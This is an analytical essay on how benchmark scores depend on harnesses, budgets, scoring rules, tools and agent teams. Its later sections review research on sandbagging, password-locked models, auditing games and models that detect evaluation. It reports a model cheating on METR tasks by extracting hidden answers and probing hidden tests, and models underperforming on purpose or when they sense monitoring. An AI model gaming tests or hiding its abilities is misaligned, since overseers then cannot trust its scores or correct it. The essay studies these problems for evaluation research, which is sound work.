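Changing the harness can matter even more than adding compute. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and it scores players on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also saved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction when the history grew long. The full results were:

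| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores differ by 36 points. Changing the effort level moved the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, where there was little room left to improve. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,300 with the Provider Adapter and $26,100 in the Standard harness, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the Provider Adapter's higher score.

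OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make OpenAI's explanation quite believable.

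These experiments are a problem for the claim that capability doesn't depend on conditions, though there is a good defense of it. The better harness only lets the model remember its own reasoning and doesn't solve any part of the games, so perhaps it removes an obstacle and Astra's real ability was already 98.6%. That may be right about Astra, but the tester then has to know which obstacles to remove. A tester with only the Standard harness couldn't have told from the score that Astra could score 36 points higher with a better one.

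Changing the harness also didn't eliminate the difference between the models. Sol with the better settings still scored lower than Astra in the Standard harness, although OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize's scores for Astra come from a semi-private set. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparisons between developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many news reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

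### Three rules for counting cheating

Even after testers finish running a model, its score can depend on how they count what it did. METR (2026) ran Sol on its software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

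METR estimated Sol's 50% time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the weights and recorded behaviour are the same. When METR (2026) introduced the current task set in January, it estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it would take about 600 days of progress to raise the estimate 24-fold, as the choice of rule does here.

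None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the estimate too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as success gives the model credit for skills the task wasn't meant to measure. Throwing the attempts away left METR without data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. As a result, the data barely limit the top of the interval, which is more than five years of full-time work.

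The rule for scoring cheating can also change how Sol ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If its cheating counts as success, Sol's figure rises to over 270 hours, which would put it far ahead of both, though a fair comparison would have to score their cheating the same way.

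METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. This is a sensible use of the common ability that runs across benchmarks, but it is an indirect argument that replaces a failed measurement. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions may affect how often a model cheats. If so, a tester could change the estimate by rewording them, even with the same scoring rule.

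In a milder example, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% when it moved to its new task set in January, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR also changed its testing software, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. But a uniform change of scale would have moved all four estimates in the same direction.

### Novices in a laboratory

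So far, better conditions have mostly raised the score. Conditions can also lower what a person gets from a model, and the user is probably the best example of such a condition. Treating a test result as a lower bound assumes that other people can reproduce the testers' conditions, which a novice may not be able to do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had the internet without AI tools. The other half had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff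 who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The study mainly measured how many people finished a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hurt.

Other results favored the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, at 69% against 55%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with no benefit or slight harm, but they make a large benefit on a typical task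 unlikely.

This is much less help than one might expect from benchmark scores, since leading models had already beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Those tests have expert-written questions and an answer key for finding mistakes, whereas the novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, recognise wrong answers and carry out the procedure by hand. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the other group. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

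Hong and colleagues think part of the shortfall arose because the novices failed to draw out capabilities the models had. But they found no sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells. The heavy users may have asked poor questions, or a written answer may be a bad way to learn what healthy cells look like. The trial had no group of experts using the same models, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the users.

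The trial was also too small, given how few people completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help.

Most of the trial ran on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The result therefore can't show what a novice could do with a model released in 2026, or with one inside software built for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. A determined group would probably have more than eight weeks and might include someone with training. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects, because participants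 had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

### How often studies state their conditions

If scores depend this much on conditions, readers need to know those conditions. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic claims about AI that first appeared in May 2026, found that most papers don't give enough detail. It identified 18,574 papers that test language models on applied tasks, and could check the full text of about 4,760. Only 18.4% of those gave the date of the test. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on or off. Astra's scores in the Standard harness differed by 27 points between maximum reasoning effort and none.

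Despite this, an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. A reader could easily conclude that "AI fails at this task" from a paper that tested one small model with no tools and its reasoning switched off. *Frontier Lag* can't show how many such conclusions are wrong, because it didn't rerun any of the tests.

The audit also estimates that the median paper tested models 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index below the best one available at the time. That is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the researchers had to guess the test date for most papers, usually by subtracting 180 days from the publication date. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that report their dates may be more careful in other ways, so the true figure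 could lie between the two.

More careful publications also omit details of how models were tested. An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, cited in *Frontier Lag*, covered 159 medical papers in leading journals. Almost all named the model version, but only about half gave the exact prompt, and 6% stated whether the model had web access. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their own study, including developers' system cards and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% did not state a token budget and 46% did not state a limit on the number of submissions. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a low score was due to the model or to the limits the tester set.

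### Which scores barely move

HealthBench scores hardly changed with the length of the run, and later models did little better than earlier ones, so this benchmark at first seems to come closest to measuring a fixed quantity. But a single run's score rose when the model could submit several answers. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget into ten separate runs and counted only the best, the share of cases above their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. Some of that increase comes simply from keeping the best of ten varying answers.

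SWE-Bench Pro scores are steadier in this respect. Splitting the budget into ten runs raised the success rate only from 67% to 70%, and nearly doubling an already large budget added almost nothing. However, allowing repeated submissions within a run added 14 points over the first answer, and most published tests that state a limit allow only one submission. The score is stable once the model has enough budget and a few chances to correct itself, but it still depends on the test conditions.

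A flat score can also come from the limits of the test. Astra's results with the Provider Adapter barely moved because they were already close to 100%, and Sonnet 4.5's results on The Last Ones stopped rising at a low level. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that HealthBench scores may be flat because of their scaffold or the small model that graded the answers. Ruling this out would take more experiments with different scaffolds.

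Scores changed most on tasks where a model can try something, see what happens and build on it, such as hacking puzzles, command-line jobs and unfamiliar games. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that this opportunity to search, check and revise matters more than the subject of the task. Humanity's Last Exam partly fits the pattern, since its questions involve no tools but scores rose a good deal when the model was told which answers were wrong. Finding flaws in a web browser and turning them into a working attack is a long task with plenty of feedback. On such tasks, failure with one budget and one harness is weak evidence about what the same model would do with a larger budget or a better harness.

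## Experiments on combining models, tools and skills

An attack on a browser takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Simple arithmetic shows why predicting success on such a task from tests of each step, or a system's abilities from tests of each component, is harder than it sounds. Those tests would be enough if combining parts created nothing new, as the stock picture assumes.

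### Chained steps and checkers

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and it fails if it gets any step wrong. Its success rate on the whole task is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Now add a checker, a program that can tell whether a step is right but can't do the step itself. If the model gets up to *k* tries at each step, its success rate becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>.

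For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| System | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% model | 50% | 0.1% |
| 50% model, checker and four tries | 94% | 52% |
| 90% model | 90% | 35% |
| 99% model | 99% | 90% |

The checker alone would score zero on this task, but adding it to the 50% model helps more than switching to the 90% model would. It also takes little extra computation, because the model needs fewer than two tries per step on average.

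These figures depend on several assumptions, and the most important is probably that the checker checks every step. If it can only check the finished task, four complete attempts raise the 50% model's success rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, and reaching 52% would take about 760 attempts. The checker also has to be reliable. If it lets through one wrong answer in ten, the success rate falls from 52% to 25%.

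The formula also assumes that each try is independent. A model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from three more tries. Steps may also depend on one another, though this can raise the success rate. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half of all tasks and 81% on the other half, for an average of 90%. It will complete about 51% of ten-step tasks, not 35%, because its mistakes are concentrated in the harder half. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes also doesn't need to get every step right the first time.

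### Whether training adds skills or sharpens them

Something similar may happen inside a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new capabilities or only brings out what the model already had. One argument for the second view is that a model can't earn a reward for a solution it never produces.

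*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes the first view. Its researchers invented puzzles based on four algebraic systems, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one system, each element is a sequence of three letters. The model combines two elements by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on puzzles with a single operation, then tested them on puzzles with two to five.

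Before training, the models failed some of the test puzzles in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these puzzles at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%. The paper's explanation is that success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps 0.2% of the time, but at 70% per step it completes them 17% of the time. The results followed this pattern fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 between the product of the single-step success rates and success on the whole puzzle.

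Whether the longer solutions were a new capability depends partly on the test conditions. An untrained model with a 30% chance of getting each step right would complete 74% of the five-step puzzles if a reliable checker gave it eight independent tries per step, far more than the trained model completes without a checker. A tester who saw 128 failed attempts might therefore conclude that the model lacked a capability that the same weights could show with a checker.

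Training rewarded the average result, and Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

Other experiments suggest that models often can't combine skills they have learned separately. The earlier study *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models pairs of mathematical skills, without training them on any problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill. If the skills combined like independent steps, such a model should solve at least 48% of the problems that need both, but the models nearly always failed to combine them.

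*Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. All the models first learned the separate calculations from worked examples, and some also saw two-part chains. Reinforcement learning on longer chains then helped only the models that had seen two-part chains. *Select and Improve* acknowledges a tension with work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

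A few examples of combination can make a large difference. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems into two-part problems, trained models on them and then tested the models on three-part problems:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary training | Training with two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

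With the two-part problems, the smallest model did about as well as a model more than three times its size did without them.

How well a model combines skills also depends on how the parts fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An expression such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) splits the work evenly between its two sides, while 50 − (3 × (4 + 7)) puts most of it on the right. Models learned shallow, balanced expressions first and remained unreliable on those with most of the work on the right. But they did learn to use more numbers than in their training problems and to build some expressions with shapes they had never seen.

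So an evaluator who knows a model has two skills can't safely assume that it can combine them or that it can't. Multiplying the success rates worked quite well for the invented algebra puzzles but badly for *OMEGA*'s problems. The difference can't simply be that chains are easy, because *Select and Improve* used chains too.

### Forecasting bots and their tools

In *Position*, Goemans and colleagues call improvements from tools and scaffolds "systems gains". Some of the best public evidence on these gains comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. It runs tournaments in which forecasting bots built on language models compete, and it enters its own simple bots as baselines.

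Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares eleven forecasting bots from early 2026 that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, including no search. The bots received peer scores, which compare a bot's accuracy with that of the other bots, so zero is average. The best setup averaged 3.47 points per question, with a 95% interval from −2.04 to 8.99, and Metaculus concluded that any differences could be noise.

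Search can help with forecasting. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better.) How much search helps might depend on the questions, the way each system searches or the model's skill at using what it finds. In any case, search doesn't add a fixed amount to a model's score.

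Whole scaffolds showed a clearer benefit. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat their baseline, which used the same model (GPT-5), by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models. At that rate, the full range of gains equals about 6 to 12 months of progress.

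This estimate is useful but rough. The comparison used the five most successful bots, so some of their lead was probably luck. They also used more computation. Prize-winning bots made about 28 model calls per question, while the others made 7. But Metaculus's simple bots, the baseline, already search the news and combine five forecasts, so the nine months measure the advantage of an elaborate scaffold over a simple one rather than over a bare model.

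Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimates how good the best systems should be by extending the trend for plain models to July 2026 and then adding nine months for scaffolding. This is reasonable as a quick guess, but it assumes that scaffolding helps newer models as much as it helped GPT-5. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), good scaffolding is worth nine months "only on top of the right model". Better prompts alone couldn't bring a weaker model up to the level of the leading ones.

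The advantage also seems to have changed over time. Metaculus's best simple bot finished 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus takes this as a sign that models have become better at using scaffolds. The fall between the first two tournaments supports this, but the third result adds little, because 14th of 134 and 18th of 173 are both just outside the top tenth. Many of the leading bots in spring also used GPT-5.4, while the best simple bot used the older GPT-5.1, so part of their lead may have come from the newer model.

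### When more agents make things worse

Another way to build a larger system is to have several agents (models that act in repeated steps) work together. Metaculus tried a simple version of this by combining the forecasts of its best bots and comparing them with those of ten professional forecasters. The top bot alone scored 4.5 points below the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them, but larger teams did worse.

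A vote among three advisers shows how this can happen. If each is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent but one adviser is right 80% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right 74% of the time, which is worse than asking the best adviser alone. So a team can do better than its best member only if the other members are good enough and make different mistakes.

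Most agent teams do more than vote. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated with one another or did some of both. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts, and matched the total number of reasoning rounds so that a team couldn't win just by working longer.

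The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score, averaged across models:

| Tasks | Single agent | Best reported change | Worst reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

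Across all the tasks and teams, the average change in score was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely by task. Teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher on financial analysis and 50% lower on Minecraft planning.

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read the news about a merger while another went through official filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. By contrast, a single agent could make a wall in Minecraft in three steps, by looking up the recipe, putting the blocks in place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. The agents used up much of their limited budget sending messages to each other.

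Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The evidence is weaker for software engineering and command-line tasks, where each arrangement attempted only 20 tasks. A relative loss of 2% in software engineering is about one percentage point, much too small to be meaningful with so few tasks.

Smaller studies also found that the type of task matters. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance usually rises as agents are added, then falls. On logical reasoning it fell from the start, and a Llama model's accuracy dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight. *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation* (2025) reported that larger teams generally performed better, though barely so in mathematics. The smallest team in that comparison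 had three agents, so it doesn't show whether three were better than one.

A single agent may be able to provide some of the benefit of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) gave one agent a library of skills to choose from, and the agent came close to a team's results while using far fewer tokens. Past a certain library size, however, it began to choose badly because too many skills were easy to confuse, so adding a useful skill could make the system worse.

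These losses don't mean that access to more agents lowers the best result a person can get. Anyone whose team does badly can go back to using one agent, and someone with a larger budget could let every team member work for as long as a single agent does. The losses are a problem mainly for evaluators, who may greatly underestimate a model if they test it in a badly designed team, or if they test only a single agent on tasks that a team could divide.

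### Why the parts don't add up

Adding up capabilities would require a unit that has the same effect in every system, and success rates don't provide one. Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 60% raises success on a ten-step task from 0.1% to 0.6%, while raising it from 90% to 100% raises success on the task from 35% to 100%.

Taking logarithms solves part of the problem, but the value of a part still depends on how it connects to the others. When a task needs every part to work and the parts are independent, their success rates multiply, so the logarithms of those rates add. When any one part is enough, the failure rates multiply instead. Two independent parts that each work half the time will succeed 25% of the time if the task needs both, and 75% if either will do.

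Improvements can also affect one another. Suppose an evaluator tests a better model and a checker separately on a ten-step task, with these results:

| | One try per step | Checker and two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% model | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 60% model | 0.6% | 17.5% |

The better model alone adds 0.5 percentage points to the success rate and the checker alone adds 5.5, so adding these gains predicts a rate of about 6% with both. The actual rate is 17.5%. The checker helps the better model more in percentage points, but it multiplies the weaker model's success rate by 58 and the better model's by only 29, so it helps the weaker model more on a logarithmic scale. A statistician could construct a scale on which these gains add up, but it would fit only systems that work this way.

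It is also unclear what the parts are. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) defines skills as the reusable primitives that a task requires, and maps their dependencies in a graph. This suits the paper's algorithmic tasks, which break down into clear skills. The skills needed to find a new flaw in a browser are harder to separate and count, a problem that also affects capture-recapture.

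Still, adding up the parts is sometimes a good approximation. If a company has a thousand unrelated documents to translate, two copies of a model will translate about twice as many in a day as one, because the translations don't need to be combined and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

Effects can also be close to additive when averaged over many tasks. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, average performance rose at a roughly steady rate with a model's score on a general index, under all five arrangements. A simple formula based on the model's index score, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. A formula with 20 parameters, including detailed measures of how the agents worked together, explained 37%. The strength of the underlying model is therefore a useful guide to a system's average performance, but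 most of the variation remained unexplained. Kim and colleagues had more success predicting which arrangement would work best for a given model and task, choosing correctly in 87% of new cases.

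## Experiments with models that hold back in tests

Larger budgets, better harnesses and extra agents show what a model can do only if the model makes full use of them. In the stock picture it does, because the thing measured does not react to measurement. This assumption is hard to test because evaluators usually have no independent way to know a model's true level, so researchers have built models whose true level they know.

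### Four reasons for a low score

Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hacking puzzles. It may be unable to solve the others, or the testers may have used a poor prompt or too small a budget. It may also have refused, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests, or it may be sandbagging. Different changes should raise the score in each case:

| Reason for the low score | Change that should raise it |
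|---|---|
| Inability | Training that teaches the model something new |
| Poor elicitation | A better prompt, more tools or a larger budget |
| Trained refusal | Using a version without refusal training |
| Deliberate underperformance | Removing whatever in the test sets it off, or training on the task |

In practice, the reasons a model underperforms are hard to separate. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 32 cases in which models gave up on a task with ample resources left, without being prompted to. Some may have had no chance of finishing, while others might have continued in a different scaffold.

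Fine-tuning can raise the score in all four cases, so the tester can't tell from a rise which one applied. As with reinforcement learning, the training may also have created the ability instead of bringing it out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

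Psychologists can sometimes detect when people deliberately do badly on multiple-choice tests. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,300. A person who scores 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers. So although a score far below chance is good evidence of hidden knowledge, a model that scores near chance may still know the answers.

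### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created cases in which the researchers know the right answer. They trained a model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. With the password, it performs at full strength. A tester who doesn't have the password then tries to reach that level by other means, and the share of the gap that the tester recovers is

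*R* = (*s*<sub>elicited</sub> − *s*<sub>locked</sub>) / (*s*<sub>password</sub> − *s*<sub>locked</sub>).

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, *R* is 30/40, or 75%.

Fine-tuning worked well in many of these experiments. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole solution. On a fourth task, explaining mistakes in code, performance stayed well below the password level no matter how many reference answers the researchers used.

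Poor demonstrations were less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of the level it reached with the password. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

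Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise correct answers but no demonstrations, and it works only if the model produces some correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on the two programming tasks but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very small model that was very bad at the problems. One of the methods generated 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would produce about six correct solutions in the first round. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one correct solution in all 32,000 attempts.

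### Later tests with mixed results

Later studies found that no single method works on every model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reports that Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions by prompting alone. But on a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on their "circuit-broken" model, whose training had disrupted its internal processing of the task.

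*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared methods on four versions of Mistral, a small open-weight model. Light fine-tuning here trains a small set of added weights, and full fine-tuning changes all of them:

| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Light fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
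| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

A tester who relied on fine-tuning would greatly underestimate the two password-locked models, and one who relied on prompting would greatly underestimate the circuit-broken base model. The fine-tuning results also varied between trials, with a reported spread of up to 17 points.

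*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a method that alters a model's internal activations. The method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores in two Mistral models, but only 44% in a locked version of Google's Gemma. For example, if Gemma had scored 25% when locked and 65% with the password, the method would have raised its score to about 43%. A tester without the password could not have known that another 22 points were missing.

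### Auditors who did not know which models were locked

In those experiments the researchers knew that the model was underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether auditors could detect underperformance for themselves. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test, and another team had to identify those two. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, and another 80 when they could also train them.

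Without training, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and suspected all three honest ones. One of the honest models was a small model with an inflated parameter count, so the auditors expected more from it than it could do and mistook its inability for sandbagging.

Prompting also misled them, because many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, improved the honest models as much as the underperforming ones.

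Once training was allowed, the auditors classified two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored both underperforming models' full performance on the demonstrated task, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. But fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. That would help testers measure how well a model can do, but it would help less in determining whether the model was holding back.

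In one case the password raised a model's score on a set of hacking puzzles by 13 points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. The training may have taught the model something new, or it may have fixed ordinary poor elicitation that the password didn't. So even when researchers build in a "true" level, it describes performance under certain conditions, not the model's maximum.

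Training the models not to refuse cut refusals to nearly zero without improving any model's test scores. This suggests that trained refusal and underperformance are separate problems, at least in these models, though earlier studies found that such training could help with both.

Another method is to add random noise to a model's weights, which may disrupt the underperformance before it disrupts the ability. The evidence for this method is mixed. Mahran describes a study by Tice and colleagues in which noise significantly raised the scores of models told to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Taylor and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their trained models. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model underperformed and 1.04 times on tasks where it didn't, a difference too small to identify individual cases of underperformance.

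### How far a lock stands in for a strategy

A password lock is a simple rule that researchers train into a model, whereas a model that underperformed for its own reasons might do so in response to much more complicated features of its situation. Greenblatt and colleagues also gave their models extra training on each task before locking them, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to bring out.

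They directly tested the worry that fine-tuning adds only a shallow lock. Using very small models and an artificial task, they compared locks added by fine-tuning with locks present from the start of training. The locks present from the start took two to four times as much data to remove, but they were eventually removed too.

Taylor and colleagues think real sandbagging might be harder to remove, because a model could adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities. But it might be easier to notice, since a model that has to reason about when to underperform may do so in text that testers can read. Their locked models didn't need to reason about this. Both locked models came from Llama 3.3 70B, so the results may not carry over to other models.

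We therefore have little reason to trust a method that fails on a locked model to work on subtler underperformance. Success on a locked model is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than failure.

### Whether models react to being tested

A model that underperforms only in tests must be responding to something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic and others showing that leading models can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently when they do. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models underperformed more when researchers made the evaluation more prominent in the prompt.

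Mahran recounts an example from Tice and colleagues in which researchers told the model Mistral Large to do its best but left a note that gave it an incentive to do badly. It scored 66.6% on 30 school mathematics problems. When the researchers removed a phrase about monitoring from its instructions, it returned to full performance.

This is fairly strong evidence that models sometimes react to measurement, but it shows little about how often they do so in ordinary tests, because the researchers supplied the incentive or made the evaluation prominent. A model that recognises a test also won't necessarily underperform. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't reliably hide sandbagging without special training, though they say they can't give strong assurances.

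### What 300 failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails a task in all 300 independent trials. If its success rate were 1%, it would have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. After *n* failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large, so 3,000 failures would lower it to about 0.1%.

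The trials have to be independent, however. If the testers ran 10 tasks 30 times each, and the model always fails or always succeeds on a given task, they have only 10 independent results. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 26%.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a model always fails when it recognises a test and succeeds 40% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of the trials, its success rate in testing is 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.4%. The chance of 300 straight failures is then 0.996<sup>300</sup>, or about 30%, and a tester who saw them would put the success rate below 1%, although it is 40% in ordinary use. Running 3,000 trials would almost certainly produce a success, because the model would fail to recognise about 30 of them. But if the model recognises every trial, no number of trials would produce a success.

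### What behaviour alone can establish

Mahran asks what testers could learn from an unchanged model's behaviour, even with unlimited trials. His theory starts from the idea that an agent can respond only to differences it can perceive.

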